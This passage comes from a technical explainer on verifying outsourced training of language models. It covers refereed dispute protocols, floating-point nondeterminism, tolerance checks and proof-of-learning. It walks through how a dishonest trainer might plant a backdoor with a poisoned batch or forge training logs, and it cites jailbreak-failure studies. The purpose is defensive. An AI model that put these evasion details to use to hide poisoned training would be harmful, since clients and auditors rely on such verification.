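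The two phases have to be linked, or a dishonest trainer could send records in Phase 2 that contradict what it committed to in Phase 1. Suppose the Phase 1 hash covered only the weights and the optimizer state. Y has committed to a false state after the disputed step, but it could still send the list of records that an honest trainer would send in Phase 2. The two lists would be identical, and the referee would have no disputed operator to check.

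Verde closes this gap by defining the hash of a checkpoint as the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the record hashes of the step that produced it. In Phase 2, the referee recomputes the root from each trainer's list and compares it with the hash from Phase 1. If Y sends honest records, their root does not match the hash Y sent in Phase 1. The root still commits Y to the new state, because the optimizer nodes' records include the hashes of the updated values.

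This makes checkpoints take more computation to hash, because the trainers have to hash every tensor in the step that leads to one. It also requires all their intermediate results to match, so a trainer that reaches the right weights using a slightly different graph will still have a different root.

### How the referee decides

The two records for the disputed node can differ in three ways.

The first is a difference in the graph itself, meaning the operator, its settings or its connections. The referee knows which model the client specified, so it only has to check which record matches it.

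If the graph matches but the hash of an input tensor does not, the referee checks where the input came from. For a weight or an optimizer value, it asks each trainer for a Merkle proof that its hash belongs to the checkpoint they agreed on. Only the honest trainer can provide one. If the input came from another node, the referee requests that node's record and looks for the hash among its outputs. Both trainers agree on this earlier record, because the disputed node is the first one on which their lists differ.

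In the remaining case, the inputs match but the outputs differ. This is the only case where the referee has to do any of the model's arithmetic. It gets the input tensors from the trainers, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operator and compares the hash of its result with the two claimed hashes.

If an operator is too large for the referee's computer, it can be split into smaller ones. A matrix multiplication, for example, can be split into multiplications of a matrix by a vector. Arun and colleagues estimate that each of these needs dozens of megabytes of memory for the largest operator in most language models, even with long input texts. They expect the referee to use about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. They implemented the protocol in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Their benchmarks measure the overhead of making the operators reproducible,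 but the paper gives no timings for a complete dispute.

### What happens to a poisoned batch

Suppose Y tries to insert a backdoor. It trains as agreed for 59,999 steps, replaces the declared batch with poisoned examples at step 60,000, and then returns to the declared data. Its weights differ from X's from step 60,000 onwards, so the two final hashes differ and the client starts a dispute.

With N = 20, the trainers' first 14 checkpoints match and the fifteenth, at about step 60,718, does not. The trainers re-run this segment and two smaller ones within it, which narrows the dispute to step 60,000. In Phase 2, their lists first differ where the batch enters the graph. Both trainers have the same graph and starting weights but different hashes for the batch, so the dispute is about an input. The referee has the client's training data. It hashes the batch declared for step 60,000, finds that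 the result matches X's hash, and rejects Y without running any of the model's operators.

Y could try to hide the swap by putting the hash of the declared batch in its records. X's and Y's records would then list the same inputs but different outputs for the first operator that processes the examples. The referee would run that operator on the declared batch and find that Y's output is wrong.

Editing the weights directly would not work either. If Y changes the output of an optimizer node, the referee finds the error by recomputing that node. If Y records the correct output but starts the next step with different weights, it cannot produce a Merkle proof for them. Y might also add an operator that writes the backdoor into the weights, but the client's graph would not contain it.

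### Costs and limits

The client has to pay for at least two complete runs. Two runs like Open-1B's take about 64,000 GPU-hours, a third less than a vote among three trainers. Making the operators reproducible adds overhead to each run. Arun and colleagues put the total overhead at less than a factor of ten, far below that of a cryptographic proof. The second run also exposes the client's data to another outside company.

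If all the trainers are dishonest, the client may accept a false result. Trainers that deliver the same false weights never enter a dispute. If their weights differ, the referee will expose all but one trainer and accept the remaining trainer's result, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. The referee may notice that its own calculation matches neither of two claims, but not always. For instance, one liar may have done the disputed step correctly and cheated at a later step that the referee never examines.

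Arun and colleagues also leave some practical problems open. Trainers need a reason to take part in disputes as well as to train, and the paper only suggests that an existing protocol for blockchain disputes might serve as a template. It mentions a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as a possible referee but does not provide one. Ethereum's smart contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so checking even a single operator there would be awkward. A client that acts as its own referee doesn't have this problem.

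### Use so far

Most of Verde's authors work at Gensyn, which says in an undated blog post, *Verde Verification System In Production*, that it has put the system into use. The only current use the post names is Judge, Gensyn's service for evaluating AI models' answers. In Judge's first application, described in Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, several models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appears piece by piece. A judge model then decides from the evidence which answer is right, and others can check that the decision came from that model.

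Judge only runs inference with a finished model, so it provides no evidence about how well Verde settles disputes over the backward pass or optimizer update in a training step. The account of the deployment is also the company's own, and neither post gives the number of disputes settled or the resources used to settle them.

The production post describes how Verde would handle training, with one change from the 2025 paper. The trainers combine the roots for all their training steps into a higher-level Merkle tree. This resembles the stronger commitment that Nehab and Teixeira recommend, and it would let the referee safely merge trainers that report the same root, but the trainers have to compute a root for every step.

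The same post proposes a variant that needs less computation because only one trainer does the full run. A second party repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints, and the two go through the dispute procedure if their results differ. Like other sampling methods, this can miss cheating. If the run has 20 intervals and the trainer cheats in one of them, the chance of detection is 5 percent, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the trainer's gain from cheating to make it unprofitable. Gensyn suggests a penalty far above the payment for the job. This would deter a trainer trying to save money more reliably than it would deter a saboteur.

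*Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to work on the system, won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. For training, the published hashes of Open-1B already make Phase 1 unnecessary. Someone who repeats that run and gets a different result can find the disputed training step by comparing their hashes with the published ones, and would then only have to search within that step.

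## Why identical training runs give different weights on different hardware

Voting, sampling and refereed games all depend on honest trainers producing identical bits. With ordinary software and hardware, honest trainers often get different bits, mostly because of rounding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number is stored in a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The leading 1 is not stored but still counts, which gives 24 significant bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012, and the gap doubles at each power of two. When an exact result falls inside a gap, the processor normally rounds it to the nearer neighbour. If it lies exactly halfway, the processor picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0.

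Adding the numbers 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ in two different orders gives two different answers:

- (1 + 2⁻²⁴) + 2⁻²⁴ = 1. The first sum lies halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, so it rounds to 1. The second addition then does the same thing again.
- 1 + (2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴) = 1 + 2⁻²³. The two small numbers add up to exactly 2⁻²³, and the format can represent 1 + 2⁻²³, so nothing needs rounding.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. Two machines that group the same terms differently can get different results even though both follow the rules of the format and neither has malfunctioned.

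Training programs often keep a running total in 32 bits and then round it to 16 bits to save memory. The rounding removes most of the small differences between totals but enlarges a few. Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two orders. The two 32-bit totals differ by about 0.000002, but they round to 23.375 and 23.390625 in 16 bits, a difference about 8,000 times as large.

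### Deterministic or bitwise reproducible

Donaghy and colleagues point out that people often confuse determinism with bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives those bits on different hardware, such as another type of GPU or a CPU. The deterministic mode in PyTorch and similar frameworks provides only determinism.

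It is fairly easy to get deterministic results from a model that has already been trained. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran two popular inference programs on NVIDIA GPUs without turning on deterministic settings. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU type, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same, even when the runs used A100s rented from two cloud providers. Changing the number of texts in a batch usually changed the results for the first text, but changing the content of the other texts did not, except in some models with weights compressed to integers.

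Training is harder to make deterministic than inference because the backward pass uses different code and the GPUs also have to combine their gradients. It can still be deterministic across machines of the same kind. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used a compiler that fixes the order of instructions and confirmed that 15 healthy machines gave the same results for the same computation.

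### Sources of difference inside a GPU

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum that may have thousands of terms. The GPU divides the work among many parallel units and combines their partial sums. How it divides the work depends partly on the chip. An A100 has 108 active groups of processing units, while an H100 has 132. On one type of GPU, the division usually depends only on the software version and the shape of the arrays, so the result repeats, but another type may add the same terms in a different order.

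Some programs use atomic additions, in which each parallel unit adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of the additions then varies with memory delays and clock speed, so two runs on the same GPU can differ. Atomic additions were the only cause of differences between repeated runs that Cankaya found. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave varying results with a kernel (a GPU program that carries out one operation) that used them, and identical results with another kernel.

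Atomic additions are more of a problem in training. FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of the attention layers in language models, uses them in parts of its backward pass. It has a deterministic option that makes the parallel units add their results one at a time in a fixed order. A framework's deterministic mode selects such alternatives where they exist, but the order may still differ on another GPU.

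A library usually has several kernels for the same operation and chooses one automatically. Some libraries choose by fixed rules. Others time several candidates and keep the fastest, so small fluctuations in speed can change the choice even on the same machine. To make a run deterministic, the operator has to turn off this timing or reuse an earlier choice.

Updating the software can also change the kernel. Cankaya found that the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100 differed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. The values were identical between versions 12.8 and 12.9.

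A processor can compute a × b + c with a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or with a separate multiplication and addition, which each round. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Separate instructions round the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and give 0.01, while a fused instruction gives 0.0088. Compilers choose between the two differently for different hardware. Compilation fixes the choice, so repeated runs of the same compiled program on one machine round the same way and agree.

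Hardware differs in how it handles subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the floating-point format can only store them with reduced precision. CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, whereas Apple GPUs replace them with zero. Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots also vary across hardware because GPUs often approximate them with built-in lookup tables. The approximations Cankaya tested gave the same result every time, but they differed from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last binary place.

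**Rounding in matrix units.** GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic in special circuits that add several products at once. For 16-bit inputs on an A100, the circuit aligns eight products and the running total with the largest of them, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains. Other GPUs may add a different number of products at a time or use a different window. Software can't change these details, so two GPUs may produce different results even when they receive the same numbers in the same order.

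*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification for MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, defines how to store the numbers and what their product should be mathematically. It lets each manufacturer choose the order of additions, the precision of the running total and the rounding.

### Random numbers, data order and multiple GPUs

Random numbers can cause much larger differences than those described so far, which usually begin in the last few digits. In dropout, a common training technique, the program switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. Even on one GPU, the numbers can depend on how the program divides the work. Two trainers with different random numbers would switch off different parts of the network, so their results would differ from the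 first step. Srivastava and colleagues had to write their own dropout code because PyTorch's random number function gave inconsistent results for long inputs.

Trainers can also process different data. The program that loads the examples often distributes them according to the number of GPUs, so trainers with eight and sixteen GPUs may get different batches from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this in Open-1B by fixing one order for the whole dataset before dividing it among the GPUs.

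Large runs split individual sums across GPUs as well. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different examples and the GPUs then add up their gradients. Tensor parallelism divides single matrix multiplications, and context parallelism divides long texts. These choices and the division of work within each GPU make up the parallelism layout. For a sum of eight numbers, a change in layout could mean the following:

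- Two GPUs compute (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + (x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈).
- Four GPUs first compute x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄, x₅ + x₆ and x₇ + x₈, then add the four results.

The totals can differ even if all the GPUs are identical, because the order in which the communication library combines the partial sums depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network connecting them.

In 4-bit formats, dividing the model differently across GPUs can also change the numbers being added. MXFP4 stores values in blocks of 32 that share a scale. If each GPU forms its own blocks, a different division may put a value in a block with a different scale, where it may round differently.

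The table shows what a deterministic mode can control.

| Source of difference | Repeated runs on one machine in deterministic mode | Runs on different hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sums within a GPU | Same order | Order can change with the GPU type |
| Atomic additions | Same order where a deterministic alternative exists | The alternative may use another order |
| Kernel selection | Same kernel if the software is unchanged and timing is off | Library may choose another kernel |
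| Fused multiply-add | Same instructions from the same compiled program | Compiler may choose differently |
| Subnormal numbers | Same treatment | Some GPUs replace them with zero |
| Special functions | Same approximation | Approximation can differ |
| Rounding in matrix units | Same rounding | Differs between some GPU types and vendors |
| Random numbers | Same if the seed and division of work are unchanged | Sequence can differ between platforms |
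| Data order | Same if the seed and number of GPUs are unchanged | Can change with the number of GPUs |
| Sums across GPUs | Same if the layout and communication method are unchanged | Can change with the layout, even on identical GPUs |

### How large the differences are

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through 50,000 images. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on text by Shakespeare. For both tasks, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but the distance between weights trained on different types (an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti) grew as training went on.

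These are small models on older NVIDIA GPUs. More recently, Rhyner and colleagues compared two manufacturers by training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using 4-bit matrix multiplication. Both runs started from the same state and used the same batches in the same order. They also made every operation except matrix multiplication and attention identical on the two platforms, so the difference between the runs had to come from those two.

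The training losses, which measure the model's error on each batch, differed from the first step onward. The median difference was 0.75 percent on educational web text and 1.19 percent on source code, and the largest were 13.34 and 20.10 percent, respectively. Each batch was a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. Losses on such small batches fluctuate a lot, so the largest differences might be smaller in a typical training job. CertiSum, the researchers' method for computing the sums exactly, eliminated the differences.

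Changing only the layout had a similar effect. In another test on AMD GPUs, Rhyner and colleagues switched a 4-bit run from one GPU to four after 40 steps and changed its layout three more times. The loss differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at the first step after the switch, and the difference eventually reached 4.2 percent on web text and 3.0 percent on code. A control run that saved and reloaded its state at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run exactly, so the layout changes caused the difference, not the interruptions.

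Lower precision makes a model more sensitive to such changes. Before any training, Rhyner and colleagues found that dividing Qwen3-8B-Base among four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with 4-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit. One likely reason is that 4-bit values are farther apart. Before scaling, the largest values MXFP4 can store are 3, 4 and 6. An input just below 5 rounds to 4 and one just above 5 rounds to 6, so a tiny difference near 5 can change the stored value by half.

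A deterministic mode doesn't prevent results from differing between setups. Rhyner and colleagues had a version of Qwen3-8B answer 32 general-knowledge questions in PyTorch's deterministic mode with 16-bit arithmetic. Repeating the test under the same conditions gave identical answers, but three answers changed when the model processed the questions in batches of four, and seven changed when it also ran on four GPUs.

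### How a one-bit difference grows

Suppose two runs have almost the same weights, w and w + δ, and both follow plain gradient descent with learning rate η. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, one step changes the difference from δ to about

(1 − ηλ) δ.

The difference shrinks if ηλ is between 0 and 2, and grows if the curvature is negative or ηλ is greater than 2. In a direction where it grows by 1 percent per step, it becomes a million times as large after about 1,390 steps. A large model has a huge number of directions, and the runs separate even if the difference grows in only some of them. Each step also adds new rounding differences.

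Adam can enlarge a rounding difference more suddenly. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so at the first step every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, even if its gradient is small. If rounding changes a gradient from 0.000001 to −0.000001, the weight moves about the same distance in the opposite direction.

Experiments with faulty hardware suggest that the size of the first error has little effect on how fast two runs separate. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on faulty and healthy machines. The faulty machines made errors of very different size and frequency, but on most of them the weights drifted from those of the healthy run at similar rates. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to drift too. Ma and colleagues suggest that the error starts the separation and the shape of the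 loss surface determines its speed.

After a full pretraining run, the models can behave quite differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model twice, with the original data order and bit-identical starting weights. The two new runs used the same hardware and software, so only GPU nondeterminism made them differ from each other. The original run used different machines and software. Chang and colleagues then gave copies of all the models the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse about 3,200 prompts designed to get around that training.

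These rates had a correlation of 0.985 between copies of the same pretraining run, 0.844 between runs that shared a seed, and 0.814 between runs with different seeds. Using the same starting weights and data order therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between runs with different seeds and copies of the same run. The two new runs had a correlation of 0.851 with each other, so they were not much more alike than either was to the original.

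Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the GPU type affected their models much less than changing the order of the data. Their runs were far shorter, and they measured weights and outputs instead of refusals, so the two results don't contradict each other. Chang and colleagues repeated only one base model, but their experiment is closer to what an auditor would face after a long training run. If honest reruns can differ this much, an auditor can't conclude that a trainer cheated just because the two models respond differently to some prompts.

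### When an honest trainer's hardware is faulty

Some mismatches come from faulty hardware. In silent data corruption, a defective chip miscalculates without crashing or reporting an error. A trainer may then unknowingly deliver incorrect weights, even if its equipment and settings are identical to the auditor's.

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some made no errors in a detailed check of individual layers. The worst got about 3 percent of the values wrong in the forward pass of the attention layers. When the researchers corrected the weights after every training step, the error in the gradients was never more than 5.1 percent of their overall size. Without these corrections, the weights drifted from those on a healthy machine, but the pretraining loss looked nearly the same.

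When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of the job and the finished model got every test question wrong. Each faulty machine trained the whole model by itself, which makes the effects more visible than in a cluster where one machine among hundreds is faulty.

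Such errors are rare on any one GPU but common in large runs. According to figures that Ma and colleagues cite, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during the training of Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so it had about one such interruption per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, silent data corruption would have about a 1 percent chance of affecting a run the size of Open-1B's. The true risk is probably higher, because Meta could count only the errors it noticed.

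Trainers can check for these errors during a run, but current methods miss many of them. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that repeats a step before updating the weights if certain values look wrong. It reports that the detector caught 71 percent of errors deliberately inserted into the forward pass of Llama 3.2-1B and 63 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. When an error affected only ten values, the rates were 43 and 41 percent, respectively. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps.

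In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) also found that repeating the latest training step after a warning limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But some corruption looks like ordinary numerical noise and may not trigger a warning. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable too, and think that doing part of the computation twice may be the best way to detect errors.

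Comparing hashes exactly is much more sensitive, but it can't distinguish a defective chip from sabotage. In a refereed game, an honest trainer whose chip made an error will lose to a trainer with the correct result. The referee is right to reject the weights, but the client can't treat the verdict as proof of fraud.

The disputed operation may help show whether the hardware failed or the trainer cheated. A defective chip is unlikely to substitute different training examples or add an operation to the model's graph. It could more plausibly produce a few wrong values in one matrix multiplication, although a dishonest trainer could try to make its changes look like this. A contract could require the trainer to repeat the work from the last agreed checkpoint on another machine, and reserve large penalties for cases with further evidence of intent. If the parties compared hashes during the run,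 they would discover an error soon after it occurred, and the trainer would have less work to repeat.

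## Accepting weights that differ within a tolerance

Honest trainers that get different bits usually still get similar numbers, at least over short stretches of training. An auditor can therefore stop comparing hashes and measure how far apart two results are. It starts from one of the trainer's checkpoints, Wₜ, repeats the next k training steps, and accepts this segment of the run if its own result W′ₜ₊ₖ is close enough to the trainer's:

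d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ.

Here d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The trainer can still commit to its checkpoints with hashes, but the auditor needs the weights themselves to calculate the distance.

The test only works if δ meets this condition:

honest divergence over k steps < δ < smallest change that a cheat needs.

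The tolerance must be large enough to accept honest trainers and small enough to reject cheats, which is impossible if honest runs diverge by more than the change a cheat needs. An auditor can estimate the honest divergence by repeating some segments on different hardware. The change a cheat needs depends on the trainer's goal. A trainer that skipped half the run has to account for a large change in the weights, whereas a backdoor may need only a small one. Nobody can measure the smallest sufficient change without knowing every way to plant a backdoor.

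A single distance also does not show how the change is distributed across the weights. If rounding changes each of a model's billion weights by one millionth, the Euclidean distance is about 0.03. Changing only a thousand weights by one thousandth each gives the same distance. The auditor could also limit the largest change to any single weight, but a trainer could then spread its changes over more weights.

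### Longer segments and lower precision

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how much the weights of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, differ when the same training is honestly repeated. They reported the difference as a share of the distance between two models trained with different starting weights and data orders, which they treat as unrelated. The largest difference was about 0.1 percent of that distance when they repeated single steps, and 95.5 percent when they repeated the whole 78,000-step run from the same starting weights with the same batches. A tolerance wide enough to accept a full honest replay would therefore be almost wide enough to accept an independently trained model.

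PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the divergence over the full run to 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They brought no such reduction for the larger ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch (every 390 steps) kept the divergence lower than the deterministic settings did over the full run.

Shorter segments help because honest runs diverge more as the number of steps grows, while the change needed for a backdoor does not have to grow with it. However, shorter segments require the trainer to store more checkpoints.

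Lower precision also increases the divergence between honest runs. Rounding to 32 bits changes a number by at most about one part in 2²⁴. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the limit is one part in 2⁸, which is 65,536 times as large. The divergence grows by less than this factor, because GPUs usually add in 32 bits and trainers often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. But any growth requires a larger tolerance, which a cheating trainer can use to hide larger changes to the weights. In the 4-bit runs of Rhyner and colleagues, the losses on some batches differed by more than 10 percent between GPUs from two manufacturers.

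### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues built a verification scheme around this distance test. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that it had trained the model, and to let a client check work done by untrusted computers. During training, the trainer logs

- the weights after every k steps,
- which examples it used in each step,
- a cryptographic signature of those examples,
- settings such as the learning rate.

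The trainer encrypts and timestamps the log so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have published it first. The verifier (the auditor, in this scheme) then does the following:

1. It checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, the trainer must supply a valid log for that model as well.
2. For each epoch, it calculates the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and ranks the segments by this distance.
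3. It re-runs the Q segments with the largest weight updates and rejects the log if any result differs from the logged checkpoint by more than δ.

With 390 steps per epoch, k = 12 and Q = 5, the verifier repeats about 15 percent of the training. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, while someone who joins unrelated checkpoints has to include a large update somewhere.

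That rule is a poor fit for a client worried about backdoors. A poisoned segment need not have an unusually large update, and the trainer knows in advance which segments the verifier will prefer. A random sample at least gives every segment a chance of being checked. The scheme also has a different security goal, which is to ensure that producing a false log takes at least as much computing power as honest training. This may not deter a saboteur, who may be willing to do all the training and some extra work.

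### Forged training logs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) soon reported that the scheme missed even that goal, because someone with a finished model and its training data could produce a log that passed verification with significantly less work than training the model takes.

Congyu Fang and all seven researchers who proposed the original scheme replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They accepted Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but disputed the evidence. They could not get one of the attacks to work, and found that Zhang and colleagues had not demonstrated it either. Another attack worked only with long segments and a wide tolerance. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 percent, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor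 of ten. The verifier is supposed to choose these values, so it could have prevented the attack.

However, Fang and colleagues then presented their own attacks, which needed less computation and worked even if the forger could not choose the settings. One exploited the fixed tolerance. The size of an honest update varies during training, so a tolerance that suits large updates is too loose for small ones. Another exploited the rule for selecting segments, since a forger who knows the rule can influence which segments the verifier checks.

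To deal with the fixed tolerance, they proposed one that depends on the size of the update. If g is the change in the weights according to the log and g′ is the change the verifier gets, the segment passes if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖ ‖ denotes Euclidean length. With α = 1, this rule stopped all the attacks on the tolerance known at the time. It is still very permissive. The difference between two accepted updates can be nearly as large as the updates themselves, and their directions can be almost 60 degrees apart. This may be enough to expose a log that has little to do with real training, but it would leave a lot of room for a trainer that follows the real run and adds a small change. A smaller α would leave less room, but it could also reject more honest trainers.

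The paper also states the condition on δ in statistical terms. The tolerance must be large enough to accept the share of honest updates that the verifier wants, and small enough to keep the share of accepted false updates within the verifier's limit. If the smallest tolerance that meets the first target is larger than the largest that meets the second, the verifier cannot meet both. Fang and colleagues prove that these bounds exist under certain assumptions, but nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance for a real run, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software.

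They concluded that proving the scheme secure would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forged logs as a problem for future research.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to check a trainer's log without repeating most of the steps. They used the fact that a model temporarily remembers the examples it has just seen. For an example x and weights W, they define memorization as

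M(x, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on x.

A high value means that the model predicts x better than comparable text outside its training data. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, memorization of an example usually peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then gradually declined. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

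The verifier can look for this peak in a small sample of examples from each segment. If a trainer made up a checkpoint or took it from another run, the declared examples will not show the expected rise in memorization.

The same method gives an upper estimate of how much declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorization rose over a segment for unseen examples and for a sample of the declared ones. It then finds the value below which the lowest tenth of the unseen examples fall. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below this value. If only 2 percent of the declared examples do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20 percent of the segment, since a tenth of 20 percent is 2 percent.

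These tests only evaluate the model on some examples, so Choi and colleagues report that they can take as little as 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original training. Choi and colleagues also require the trainer to fix the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to construct a second, false history that ends in the same weights. Together, the methods caught every published attack on proof-of-learning, but Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics and do not claim to have proved them secure.

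A small amount of poisoned data would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues write that any verification that uses much less compute than training is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and that would be a tiny share of a large dataset. The memorization test also covers only the examples that the trainer declares, so a trainer could use all of them, add some undeclared poisoned ones, and still produce the expected peaks.

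To find such additions, the verifier would have to re-run the segments that contain them. Choi and colleagues re-run a few suspicious segments and accept a segment if the difference between the two results is small compared with the distance the weights moved. This test again requires choosing a tolerance.

### Tolerances for inference

Tolerances are easier to set for inference, because the weights stay fixed and each run is short. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check a language model's output with a locality-sensitive hash, which, unlike SHA-256, lets a verifier recognise inputs that are similar but not identical. The provider records a summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the verifier checks whether its own values are close enough. In the reported tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, and raised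 no false alarms.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used *TOPLOC* in a reinforcement learning run, in which a model generates answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Untrusted computers generated the answers, and verifiers checked them up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced them, because a verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *TOPLOC* checked only this inference step, so it can show that the answers came from the right model, but not that a trainer used them correctly to update the weights.

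*TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operator in the model. It has two kinds, and the looser kind comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A basic operation such as an addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If a machine adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ in sequence, the error in the total is at most

γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

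For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This worst case requires all the rounding errors to have the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, γ can be about 4u√n, or 0.000015, and the bound still holds with a probability of more than 99.9 percent. For more complicated operators, the software adds up the errors from each internal step and accounts for how later steps enlarge earlier errors.

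The other kind of tolerance comes from measurements. Yao, Su and colleagues, who developed the system, ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared the outputs of every operator. They recorded the whole distribution of the differences, kept the largest values across all inputs and pairs of GPUs, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. For the language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

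A challenger who gets a result outside the measured tolerances can start a dispute, which the two sides narrow to a single operator with agreed inputs, much as in Verde. If the provider's output for that operator is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a small committee repeats the operator and votes on whether the output meets the tighter, measured tolerance. This step depends on a majority of the committee being honest.

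The researchers tested the tolerances against an attacker who knew the model and all the tolerances, and who could alter the output of every operator to change the model's prediction. When the changes had to stay within the measured tolerances, the attacker failed in all 1,250 attempts on each of three models, including Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker also failed when the researchers tripled the tolerances. With the original tolerances, the attacker closed on average at most about 4 percent of the gap between the original prediction and the target on any of the three models. The check raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

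The theoretical bounds were less secure. With the probabilistic version, the attacker changed up to 2.4 percent of Qwen's predictions, depending on how likely the target was initially. With the worst-case version, the attacker succeeded in up to 12.6 percent of attempts on Qwen and 58.6 percent on BERT-large, an older language model. These results come from one attack method, and a better one might succeed more often.

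The system slows an undisputed run only slightly. Its deterministic settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent, and a dispute required the challenger to do about as much computation as 0.4 to 1.2 forward passes. However, all the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and the 0.3 percent does not include the slowdown from using it instead of the 16-bit arithmetic in which most language models run, which is much faster on current GPUs. New hardware or software may also require measuring the tolerances again, since honestly computed results could fall outside the old ones.

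### Could this work for training?

*TAO* briefly proposes extending the method to training. As in Verde, the parties would first find the disputed training step and then the operator within it, but they would ignore differences within the tolerances. The researchers did not test this on a training run. Their theoretical bounds cover operators used in the forward pass, so the backward pass and the optimizer would need their own.

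Gensyn argues that hashing that tolerates small differences, as in *TOPLOC*, would fail in training because those differences would grow large. The company promotes a rival method and gives no data for this claim, but Jia and colleagues' full replays support it for two trainers that work independently. Even if both are honest, their weights will eventually differ by more than any useful tolerance. The search would then end at a step that both did correctly from slightly different starting states, and the referee would find no faulty operator.

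An auditor can avoid this by starting each step from the trainer's state instead of the auditor's previous result. The auditor then only has to allow for the divergence of a single step, which was about 0.1 percent of the distance between unrelated models in the ResNet-20 experiment. Gensyn's objection therefore does not rule out checking training one step at a time. However, the auditor would need access to every intermediate state, and checking all the steps would take as much computation as a full replay.

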